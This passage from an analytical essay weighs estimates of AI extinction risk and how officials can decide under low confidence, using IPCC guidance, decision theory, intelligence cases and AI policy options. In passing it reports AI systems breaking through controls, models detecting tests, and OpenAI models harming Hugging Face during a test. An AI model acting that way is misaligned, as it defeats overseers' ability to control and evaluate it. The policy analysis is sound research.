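Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. This is a reasonable concern, especially about surveys of AI safety researchers. They also note that common scoring rules reward a forecaster with a wide range of possible figures for reporting the mean, although the median might better match what people think of as her belief. This reason is weaker, because the mean is the forecaster's actual probability of extinction, as it was for Clara, so reporting it doesn't inflate the estimate.

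They deliberately leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that people who want to restrict AI have to prove their case, so only overestimates matter. That may be a fair rule for a debate about restrictions, but an official who wants to know how large the risk is also needs the reasons why forecasts might be too low, such as the superforecasters' record of underestimating AI progress.

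### Checking forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no track record could justify accepting a forecaster's unexplained number. Forecaster F always gives the right probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that she never goes below 1 percent. F is better, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this in their logarithmic scores (the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened), and about a trillion with Brier scores. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare dangers is impossible to detect.

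Those totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events in the thought experiment, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their logarithmic scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question concerned such an event, roughly 1,000 would be enough, which is a large but possible project.

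The greater difficulty is finding 1,000 questions that resemble human extinction. Someone who is good at forecasting rare earthquakes or bankruptcies may have no special insight into AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His record with elections is no reason to believe him. Their claim that forecasters' skill can't be checked therefore depends mostly on the lack of comparable questions. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to estimates of extinction, which is consistent with their argument.

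Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100. Researchers have tried rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers instead, which worked well for questions about Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that with so little evidence about AI, forecasters will copy the medians from earlier tournaments. Later estimates could then agree more closely without being more accurate.

### Reasons the public can assess

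Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned companies from publishing their AI models for anyone to download, some companies and researchers would lose a great deal, and Narayanan and Kapoor think those affected would deserve a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

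Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments already act on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He thinks they should also act on AI, because a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or higher. But in the 2023 survey, the share who did so was a majority for only some versions of the question, and never more than 51 percent.

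Tokson is right if the principle means that one disputed factual claim is enough to rule out a law, because reasonable people dispute some claim behind almost every regulation. But the principle could mean only that people burdened by a law should get an explanation they can check. That version is much easier to accept, and it counts against a ban justified mainly by a survey median.

The principle doesn't count against measures that have other justifications. A government that required AI companies to secure their testing systems could cite the attack on Hugging Face without mentioning extinction. The principle also applies only to what governments do to people. Someone who fears that an AI company is putting her life at risk can ask what entitles the company to do that, and replying that her estimate is unreliable is a poor answer unless the company has a more reliable one.

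### Policies that do not depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address the risk through policies that make sense for a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think these would probably increase the risk of extinction.

They restated the argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. There they add that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the danger, so that nobody can be sure whether some restrictions would help or harm. They recommend resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, and sort the possible measures into four groups:

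- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- paying for research on AI risks, requiring transparency from developers and hiring technical experts into government
- building early-warning systems and defences, requiring reports of incidents and protecting whistleblowers
- making powerful AI widely available, including through open models, and spreading authority over it among several regulators

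They expect the first three groups to help whatever happens. They concede that the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously while staying ready to change course.

In a comment on the 2024 essay, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He also thought that a good policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

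Englander's point is a serious problem for the fourth group of measures, which could backfire in the case that worries people most. The first three groups don't have this problem. Whether to release powerful models openly depends partly on how likely superintelligent AI is to arrive and escape control. An official who follows the advice to proceed cautiously has made a judgment about that likelihood, whether or not she puts a number on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and rejects setting "speculative" risks aside as a category.

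Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They require a stronger justification for measures with more of these features. This standard leaves more room for precaution than their 2024 essay did. They describe a rumoured plan for voluntary testing before release as relatively mild, and object mainly to licensing and to bans on open models.

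They were thinking mostly of criminals misusing a company's product. In the attack on Hugging Face a few months later, OpenAI's models did the harm during a test run by OpenAI itself. Stricter rules for such tests would respond to harm that has already happened and would apply to the company responsible. If a legislature passed them in the usual way, the rules would have none of the three features, and justifying them would not require an estimate of the probability of extinction.

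### Price's argument from high stakes

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) puts the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Similarly, emergency departments test many people whose hearts turn out to be healthy, because missing one heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test.

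His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the rate at about 1 in 100. The engineers' figure was a judgment not based on large trials, but it was much closer to the actual rate, since two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster.

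An estimate with a weak statistical basis can therefore still be worth hearing. But Price acknowledges that the engineers had designed the parts they warned about. AI researchers are talking about systems that nobody has built yet, so their judgment deserves less trust.

Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems, because they are mostly discussing different decisions. Price asks when a warning deserves serious attention, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask when it justifies limiting people's freedom. A doctor needs only a slight suspicion to order a heart test, but much stronger evidence to operate. Similarly, a low-confidence p(doom) of 10 percent, or even 0.5 percent, is enough to justify research and monitoring, but not necessarily a ban.

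Price blurs this distinction when he suggests a limit on acceptable risk. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a very rough upper limit for a technology that might destroy humanity. It would be almost impossible to show that a new technology meets that standard because, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, the safety argument itself might be wrong. If the argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in 10,000. A government that strictly enforced the limit could end up banning any technology that someone plausibly feared might cause extinction.

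The standard objection to Price's principle is Pascal's mugging. If high stakes can make up for weak evidence, anyone can demand action by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price calls the objection reasonable and gives two answers. The first is to consider the expertise of whoever is giving the warning. The second is that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. The second answer won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider those probabilities baseless. The first is better, especially if officials also ask for a plausible mechanism and some evidence that parts of it are real.

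The objection is also much weaker if officials count only people alive today. The worst possible loss is then 8.3 billion lives, and a one in a trillion chance of that is less than one hundredth of an expected death. Weak evidence can be decisive only if the stakes can grow without limit, as they can when someone counts everyone who might ever live. Narayanan and Kapoor object to that step. *Democratising Risk* similarly criticises an influential approach to existential risk for relying on expected values that are hard to justify and for holding values that most people don't share. But officials don't need to settle that debate to care about the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths.

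Price's principle also applies to warnings about precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that concentrating powerful AI in a few companies could itself make a catastrophe more likely. By Price's standard, that warning should be taken seriously too, but the principle doesn't show which danger is greater.

### The climate panel's rules for giving a number

Intelligence analysts have to give a likelihood for every major judgment, however weak the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, is more restrictive. According to the IPCC's *Annex A*, which compares its old and new methods, one of its groups used to report mostly likelihood, while another mixed likelihood with confidence. In 2010 the panel adopted common rules, set out in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea,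 Field and colleagues, 2010).

Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings determine what they may report.

| Evidence and agreement | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | a confidence level or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | a confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise just the two ratings |
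| Limited evidence and low agreement | just the two ratings |

IPCC authors may base a probability on expert judgment, but their confidence in it should be "high" or "very high". Readers of an IPCC report can therefore assume that the authors thought its probabilities were well founded. If the processes behind an outcome are poorly understood, the authors give neither a probability nor a confidence level, and instead explain what the outcome depends on and which indicators to watch. They are not allowed to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

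Under these rules, human extinction from AI would not qualify for a probability, or even for a rating of "low confidence", because evidence about the later steps is limited and agreement is low. An analyst who could report a probability of 10 percent under ICD 203 would instead report "limited evidence, low agreement", followed by an explanation.

Some of the claims that lead up to extinction would get higher confidence ratings, because under the guidance authors rate causes separately from the effects that depend on them. For example, there is now strong evidence that AI systems sometimes break through controls. Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes, such as extinction, with numbers when possible and in words when not. The panel's likelihood scale includes the term "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities of 0 to 1 percent, a range for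 which ICD 203 has no term.

Scholars have criticised the system because it is unclear how its scales for evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood relate to each other. Chapter teams have applied it unevenly, and physical scientists know the guidance better than other authors do. The panel still kept it for its Sixth Assessment Report.

The rules are ambiguous in a way that matters for AI. The rule for reporting a probability calls for high confidence. But under another paragraph, authors needn't mention their confidence when that confidence is high, which implies that they may sometimes report a probability with lower confidence as long as they say so. An author could cite that paragraph to defend "10 percent, with low confidence", although the rule for limited evidence and low agreement would still count against it.

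Leaving out the number is also risky, because a hurried reader may take "limited evidence" to mean "limited risk". This is less of a problem for the IPCC than for a report on AI, because the IPCC can present many well-supported findings about warming and sea levels alongside the gaps. For AI extinction, the missing probability is the main thing officials want to know.

### How the International AI Safety Report describes uncertainty

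The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an IPCC report on AI. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published on 3 February 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). It summarises evidence for governments but makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*). It discusses loss of control, which is broader than extinction. An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), noted that even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic.

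The interim report said that expert opinion could offer some guidance while research was scarce but "cannot replace research", a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called the probability of losing control "particularly contested". According to a passage quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think its severity makes it worth attention.

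Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that views still varied widely in the 2026 edition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evidence has grown, including evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them. But it judges the evidence too limited to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. The gaps it lists include detailed accounts of how control could be lost and estimates of the uncertainty about future abilities. The report appeared five months before the attack on Hugging Face, which added evidence about present systems but did not fill those gaps.

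In the IPCC's terms, this passage describes limited evidence and low agreement. Naming three camps is more useful than saying that experts disagree. But "modest likelihood" could mean 1 percent or 20, and the passage doesn't show how many experts belong to each camp. The Report's contributors could each write down a probability range before discussing the question, then publish the spread. The IPCC's guidance suggests that authors record their individual views first, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident.

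### Three ways to brief an official

An adviser with a poorly supported estimate can withhold the number, give it with a confidence rating, or give a range with reasons.

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Withhold the number | "AI could cause human extinction. Evidence is limited, and experts disagree sharply about how likely this is." |
| Give a number with a confidence rating | "AI is very unlikely (about 10 percent) to cause human extinction by the end of 2100. Confidence in this judgment is low." |
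| Give a range with reasons | "Informed estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100 run from far below 1 percent to more than 10 percent. The low estimates rest mainly on how hard it would be to kill everyone and on how slowly the world has usually changed. The high ones rest on fast progress in AI and on signs that it may be hard to control. Present evidence does not settle which is right." |

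Leaving a low-confidence probability out of a report avoids false precision, and it suits a report that represents many people who disagree. But policymakers will probably hear a p(doom) anyway, from a newspaper or the head of an AI company, and they will have nothing to compare it with. If they hear none, they will decide for themselves what probability a word like "could" implies.

A probability with a confidence rating is short and lets a policymaker compare AI with other dangers. But Irwin and Mandel found that readers tend to treat confidence partly as probability, so "low confidence" may make a 10 percent estimate seem smaller. The figure is also easy to repeat without its rating.

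A range with reasons is the best of the three for most policy advice. It takes longer to read, and an official can pick whichever end suits her, but it shows her that a policy has to make sense at both ends and gives the public something to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough. An individual analyst can add her own best estimate to the range. A panel whose members disagree shouldn't average their estimates to produce one, for the same reasons that averages of p(doom) are hard to interpret.

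Another reader of their essay pointed out that a single p(doom) leaves out how much a given measure would change the risk, which policymakers need to know. Human choices affect an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth only if people try to deflect it, but they affect the risk from AI from the start. Companies, for example, make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. It is therefore unclear what "the risk if nobody does anything" would mean. An adviser can avoid this problem by estimating the risk under two specific plans, such as present policy with and without mandatory outside testing. Both estimates would deserve low confidence, but they would be relevant to the decision policymakers have to make.

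## What low confidence changes in a policy decision

After an adviser has estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe with and without a policy, an official must still decide whether the policy is worth its cost. Low confidence in the estimates can make a large difference to that decision or none at all, depending in large part on whether the official can learn more before she has to choose.

### Expected value

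Decision theorists usually compare options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 100 on some scale, and a policy that costs 6 on the same scale would halve the risk. If p(doom) is 10 percent, the expected losses are:

No policy: 10% × 100 = 10

Policy: 6 + (5% × 100) = 11

The policy narrowly fails the test. It would pass if p(doom) were above 12 percent, because halving the risk would then save more than 6. In general:

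break-even probability = cost of the policy ÷ (cost of the catastrophe × share of the risk that the policy removes)

The answer is the same for Clara and David because only the average probability matters in a single choice with no chance to learn anything first. Clara's low-confidence 10 percent is the average of a one-in-five chance that the risk is 42 percent and a four-in-five chance that it is 2 percent. David's high-confidence 10 percent is the average of 9 and 11 percent. By Clara's figures, the expected loss with the policy is (1/5 × 27) + (4/5 × 7) = 11, and by David's it is also 11.

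Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that "between 40 and 80 percent" and "60 percent" mean the same to someone who has to choose immediately and has no reason to favour any part of the range. Acting on a figure below 60 percent would give the bottom of the range unjustified extra weight.

An official who does nothing because an estimate is as uncertain as Clara's is still making a choice, and Price argues that in such cases people have no alternative to rough probabilities. An official who rejects the policy because she distrusts the 10 percent is acting as if the risk were below 12 percent.

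### Ellsberg's urns

Many people don't choose by average probability, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961. In his thought experiment, urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, but nobody knows how many are black and how many are red. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. Economists call this preference for known odds over unknown ones ambiguity aversion.

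No single set of probabilities can explain these choices. Someone who prefers to bet on black from urn A seems to think black has less than a 50 percent chance in urn B and, by the same reasoning, that red does too. But the ball must be one or the other, so the two chances have to add up to 100 percent.

Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore consider ambiguity aversion irrational, especially since people will pay extra to bet on urn A. The extra payment is even harder to justify because anyone given urn B can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

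Their other objection is that caution pushes probabilities in different directions depending on what people fear. A cautious analyst would give a lower probability that the United States has found a terrorist leader but a higher probability of a terrorist attack. In both cases she would be confusing how likely an event is with how much it matters. An official who dreads extinction can treat it as a worse outcome, but if she also raises its probability, she counts the same fear twice.

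Most decision theorists see ambiguity aversion as misguided, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser. But the charge that it is contradictory assumes that everyone has a single probability for each colour. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, drop that assumption. They suggest that a person who knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability considers several, then values each bet using the probability that is worst for it.

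Suppose she thinks the chance of black could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. A bet on black is worth $40 in its worst case, and so is a bet on red in its own worst case. A bet on urn A is worth $50, so she prefers it. She hasn't contradicted herself, because she never claimed that black and red each have a 40 percent chance.

### The worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives each option f the value

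V(f) = the lowest expected utility of f under any probability in C

where C is the set of probabilities that the person considers possible. She then picks the option with the highest V. When the outcomes are losses, she picks the option whose highest expected loss is smallest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from a list of conditions on a person's preferences. Most are standard, such as the condition that someone who prefers f to g and g to h must also prefer f to h. The main change is to the condition on mixtures. In standard theory, a person who prefers one bet to another must keep that preference when each bet is mixed with the same third bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option has a guaranteed payoff. This allows for hedging. Tossing a coin to choose between betting on black and betting on red in urn B gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains,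 so a person can prefer the coin toss to either bet alone.

"Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" (1989) proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if by the worst-case rule, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility across a set of probabilities. This is a good answer to the claim that ambiguity aversion is incoherent. It doesn't show that officials ought to use the rule, or which probabilities they should put in the set.

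The rule separates Clara from David, whose averages were the same:

| | Expected loss at Clara's worst figure (42%) | Expected loss at David's worst figure (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 42 | 11 |
| Policy | 27 | 11.5 |

An official who follows the worst-case rule should adopt the policy if she relies on Clara's estimate and reject it if she relies on David's. Low confidence reverses the decision even though the two estimates are otherwise the same.

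A serious weakness of the rule is that it ignores how likely each figure is to be right. If Clara thought 42 percent had only one chance in a thousand of being right, her average would be about 2 percent. The policy would then cost 6 to prevent an expected loss of about 1, but the rule would still require it as long as 42 percent stayed in the set. Under the rule, an official should adopt the policy if the set includes any figure above 12 percent and reject it otherwise. Final estimates in the adversarial collaboration on AI ran from 0.0001 to 55 percent, so people would argue about which probabilities are credible enough to include instead of which one is right.

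An official can compromise by giving part of the weight to the average and the rest to the worst case. With Clara's estimate, the policy narrowly fails the expected-value test, so the official should adopt it if the worst case gets more than one sixteenth of the weight. With David's estimate, the official should reject it whatever the weights. Ambiguity aversion therefore has the most influence when a policy nearly passes the expected-value test and its critics and supporters are using very different figures.

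### Learning before acting

Suppose the official can find out which of Clara's figures is right before she decides. If it is 42 percent, she adopts the policy and has an expected loss of 27. If it is 2 percent, she doesn't adopt it and has an expected loss of 2. Before she knows which it will be, her expected loss is

(1/5 × 27) + (4/5 × 2) = 7

Without this knowledge, the best she could do was 10. The difference of 3 is the value of information, the expected gain from learning more before choosing. The answer would be worth up to half the cost of the policy.

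The same study would not help an official who relies on David. Both of his figures are below 12 percent, so she would reject the policy whatever she learned. Knowing that Clara has low confidence is useful because it means research could change the decision.

Research rarely gives a definite answer. Suppose a test identifies the right figure only 75 percent of the time. Clara's estimate then has a 35 percent chance of rising to 19.1 percent, which would justify the policy, and a 65 percent chance of falling to 5.1 percent, which would not. This test is worth 1.25 instead of 3. Research on AI might be worth even less in the next few years, since participants in the adversarial collaboration expected to learn little by 2030 about whether a catastrophe would happen.

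### When waiting closes the option

Learning the answer is worth 3 to an official who relies on Clara only if the official can still adopt the policy afterwards. If waiting closes that option, the answer is of no use. Even then, acting immediately has an expected loss of 11, against 10 for never acting, so a deadline alone is no reason to adopt the policy.

A deadline matters more when a policy is already worth adopting. If the policy cost 4 instead of 6, acting now would have an expected loss of 9. Waiting for the answer would have an expected loss of 6.6 if the option stayed open and 10 if it closed, so waiting would be better only if the option had more than about a 29 percent chance of staying open.

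An official should also ask how easily she could undo the policy. Suppose the original policy costs 1 to start and another 5 to continue. She could start it now, learn the right figure, and cancel the policy if the figure turned out to be 2 percent. Her expected loss would be 7.8, compared with 11 for a policy she could not cancel. Starting now would be slightly worse than waiting if she were sure she could still start later, but better if the chance of losing that option were more than about 27 percent.

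### When the policy might backfire

In the example so far, the policy always halves the risk, but nobody knows the effects of most AI policies that well. Suppose instead that the policy is equally likely to halve the risk or to raise it by half, perhaps by moving development to less careful companies. On average it then leaves the risk unchanged but still costs 6, so the expected loss with the policy is 16.

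The worst-case rule now also counts against the policy. At Clara's worst figure, doing nothing has an expected loss of 42. A policy that backfired would raise the risk to 63 percent and the total loss to 69. An official who considers the worst case for inaction has to consider it for the policy too, or the comparison is unfair.

Research also becomes less useful unless it covers both unknowns, the size of the risk and whether the policy works. If the official learned only that the right figure was 42 percent, she would still reject the policy, because its average effect would be zero. If she learned only that it would halve the risk, she would again compare 11 with 10 and still reject it. Learning both facts would be worth 1.5, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 42 percent and the policy works, in which case she would save 15. A government that pays for research on how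 dangerous AI is, but not on whether its policies would help, could therefore be unable to use the results.

### Bush and the Syrian reactor

Presidents have faced similar choices with real intelligence. In 2007 George W. Bush had to decide whether to bomb a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar. US agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear projects for years. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor, and low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program.

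In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials said they believed the claim about weapons because they could think of no other reason for Syria to want the plutonium. The low confidence rating reflected missing evidence, such as a plant for extracting the plutonium, rather than how sure the officials were.

Bush decided not to strike and proposed diplomacy instead. According to Ynetnews, he wrote in his memoir that he told Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, "I cannot justify an attack on a sovereign nation" unless US intelligence agencies said the reactor was part of a weapons program. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007.

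Friedman and Zeckhauser explain Bush's decision partly by the value of information. They argue that he lost little by waiting, because analysts thought Syria was years away from producing weapons-grade material, and that the agencies still had ways to learn more. This is only partly convincing, because officials at the briefing said the reactor had been weeks or possibly months from starting up. Bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material, so a strike could have become a much worse option long before Syria had a bomb. According to Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light*, almost everyone in Israel's debate agreed on the need to destroy the reactor before it started.

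Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear weapons, makes the same point in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011). He can't see why anyone found it reassuring that the agencies had failed to find the other facilities, since Syria might have hidden them. Bush's decision turned out well for him partly because Israel bombed the reactor, which could otherwise have started while he waited.

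Bush's stated reason was also about justifying an attack, not learning more. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* connects the episode to the damage done by the false estimates of Iraq's weapons only a few years earlier. The case is good evidence that low confidence can stop a president from acting on a conclusion he and his advisers believe, but much weaker evidence that waiting was the right choice.

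Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, may also have used the confidence rating to influence the decision. Lewis quotes an account by the journalist Bob Woodward in which Hayden later told others that he had shaped his presentation to discourage a strike. He listed his confidence levels and emphasized the last and lowest. An adviser who wanted to prevent a restriction on AI could do the same by stressing low confidence in p(doom), without saying anything false.

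After the strike on the reactor, Syria rushed to bury the ruins. The White House (2008) said this cover-up had reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. But intelligence officials kept their confidence rating for a weapons program low because they still lacked direct evidence of the program's other parts. An agency could likewise become more worried about AI while its confidence rating stayed the same.

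### Obama and the raid on Abbottabad

In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95 percent, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60 percent. Most of the others said about 80 percent. The lowest estimate, reported as 30 or 40 percent, came from a "red team" whose job was to challenge the evidence.

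The advisers had all seen much the same intelligence. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their judgment after a run of successes, whereas he had worked on the Iraq estimates and become wary of circumstantial evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser average four of the figures (40, 60, 80 and 95 percent) to get 69 percent. They would give the red team less weight because it was told to be sceptical.

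By their account, Obama settled on about 50 percent and so gave the low estimates too much weight. Kay disputes this in *The Point Of Probabilities*, citing Obama's later complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". If Kay is right, Obama accepted that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, rather than choosing a number.

Before deciding, Obama asked for other ways to gather information about the compound. Some produced useful intelligence, but none identified the people inside. By spring 2011 the agencies had run out of practical methods. Meanwhile, the longer he waited, the more likely the occupants were to notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the prospect of learning more was the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed since autumn, and that this change was decisive. Obama approved the raid,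 and US forces killed bin Laden in May 2011.

The bin Laden case shows how a president can reasonably wait at one time and act at another on roughly the same evidence. The raid's success doesn't show which adviser had the best estimate, since bin Laden's presence was compatible with all their estimates. It also doesn't prove that the decision was sound, because a bad decision can turn out well.

Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts report directly how new information might change their estimate. In one of their invented examples, analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 percent. They also estimate that within a month they have a 35 percent chance of confirming that he is there, a 15 percent chance of ruling it out, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing new. This would give a president a strong reason to wait. In another example, the estimate is also 70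 percent, but the analysts expect that new information might move it only to 60 or 80 percent. A president who would approve the raid at any of those figures would gain nothing by waiting.

The two cases also show that a confidence level alone doesn't determine policy. Analysts had better evidence about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad and agreed more closely, yet the United States attacked only the compound in Abbottabad. The consequences of a mistake also differed, since bombing a Syrian government facility could have started a war.

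### Robust decision making

Bush and Obama at least knew which fact would settle the question. Officials dealing with AI may not agree on which probabilities are possible, how much weight each deserves or what a policy would do. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems like this. Planners test each policy against many possible futures without first agreeing on a probability, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it to cope with them. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another policy would do better in any particular one.

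One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same future. Suppose an official who relies on Clara can spend 1 to learn the right figure and keep the main policy ready. She then adopts the policy only if the figure is 42 percent.

| Plan | Expected loss if the figure is 2% | Expected loss if the figure is 42% | Largest regret |
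|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 42 | 15 |
| Adopt the policy now | 7 | 27 | 5 |
| Learn first and stay ready | 3 | 28 | 1 |

Learning first is always within 1 of the best plan in hindsight, though it is never the best itself. The official can see this without deciding how likely the 42 percent figure is to be right.

She can then work out how likely 42 percent would have to be for another plan to have a lower expected loss. Doing nothing is best only if that chance is below one in 15, and adopting the policy now is best only if it is above four in five. Learning first is best in between, which covers every average p(doom) from about 5 to 34 percent. Two officials whose estimates are 6 and 30 percent could therefore support the same plan.

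The plan's advantage depends on good research and on the policy being ready when the official needs it. If the study points to the right figure only 75 percent of the time, the plan's largest regret rises from 1 to 4.75, which is hardly better than adopting the policy now. Planners also still have to choose which futures to test, and if they left out the 42 percent figure, they would find that doing nothing was robust.

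### Four AI policies

Officials can use the same questions about cost, reversibility and learning to help compare real AI policies. Some are cheap and easy to change, while others would delay a technology that could also do a great deal of good.

| Policy | Main costs | How reversible it is | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | staff time, leaks of sensitive information | easy to change or repeal | how often AI systems break through controls |
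| Independent evaluation | access for outsiders, slower releases | easy to change or repeal | what AI systems can do and how well safeguards work |
| Preparation for a pause | legal and technical work, new government powers | fairly easy if the powers expire | whether a pause could be enforced |
| A pause | later benefits from AI | the pause can end, but nobody can recover the lost time | little, unless safety research continues |

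Incident reporting has a low break-even probability because it costs little. If a reporting rule cost 0.1 on the earlier scale and removed only one twentieth of the risk, it would be worth adopting at any p(doom) above 2 percent. It would also be useful to people with much lower estimates, because it would help prevent ordinary cyberattacks. If, in May, OpenAI had noticed and been required to report the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders might have had two months' warning. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and a rule that punished companies for every report would discourage them from looking.

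Independent evaluators can find problems that a company has missed or does not want to disclose. Officials would learn more from a rule that gave evaluators access to a company's earlier records than from the voluntary arrangement after the Hugging Face attack, when METR and Redwood Research looked at only one week of events.

Officials shouldn't expect evaluations to settle p(doom). Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave in use. Even the most useful evaluation that the adversarial collaboration considered explained only about 5 percent of the disagreement. Evaluations are still worth having because they are cheap and can catch particular failures.

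A government could prepare for a pause by passing a law that allows it to stop the largest training runs under stated conditions, finding ways to check that companies have stopped, and negotiating with other countries so that they would stop too. In the earlier example, keeping the policy available was worth up to 3 to an official who relied on Clara and could learn the right figure, even though adopting it immediately was not worthwhile. Preparation could also show whether other governments would cooperate and whether anyone could detect cheating. Officials need to know both to judge whether a pause would lower the risk or just let less careful developers take the lead.

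Preparation has risks. A government could misuse its power to stop training, and companies that expected a pause might rush to finish their largest projects before it began. Legislators could reduce the risk of misuse by making the power expire after a few years and defining the evidence that would trigger it.

A pause is much harder to judge. In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner gave an economic argument for going further than a pause. They model a benevolent planner who weighs the wealth transformative AI could bring against the chance that it causes human extinction. The planner would pay a great deal to lower even a small risk, and if she could not reduce it to zero, she might prefer to do without transformative AI altogether.

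This conclusion depends on how much good extra wealth can do. Growiec and Prettner assume that there is a limit to how well off a person can be in any year, so even enormous wealth can't make up for the loss of everyone's future. If well-being can grow without limit, the planner's choice can reverse, although she would still pay a great deal for safety. Their assumption is reasonable, but their planner acts for all of humanity, which no single government can do. A government that gave up transformative AI could not be sure that others would do the same, so its decision might remove only part of the risk. The model is a better argument for spending on safety research than for giving up the technology, because the research doesn't require everyone to cooperate.

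A pause would delay benefits that could be very large. Growiec and Prettner think that transformative AI could raise economic growth towards the growth rate of computing power, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. If growth would otherwise jump from 3 to 20 percent, a one-year delay would leave output in every later year about 14 percent lower than it would have been without the delay.

Delay could also mean that more people die. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year pause would lead to about 6 million more deaths. With a population of 8.3 billion, the pause would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many lives on average. That reduction is less than a hundredth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10 percent, almost a fifth for someone who accepts the superforecasters'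 0.38 percent, and about three fifths for someone who accepts the sceptics' final median of 0.12 percent.

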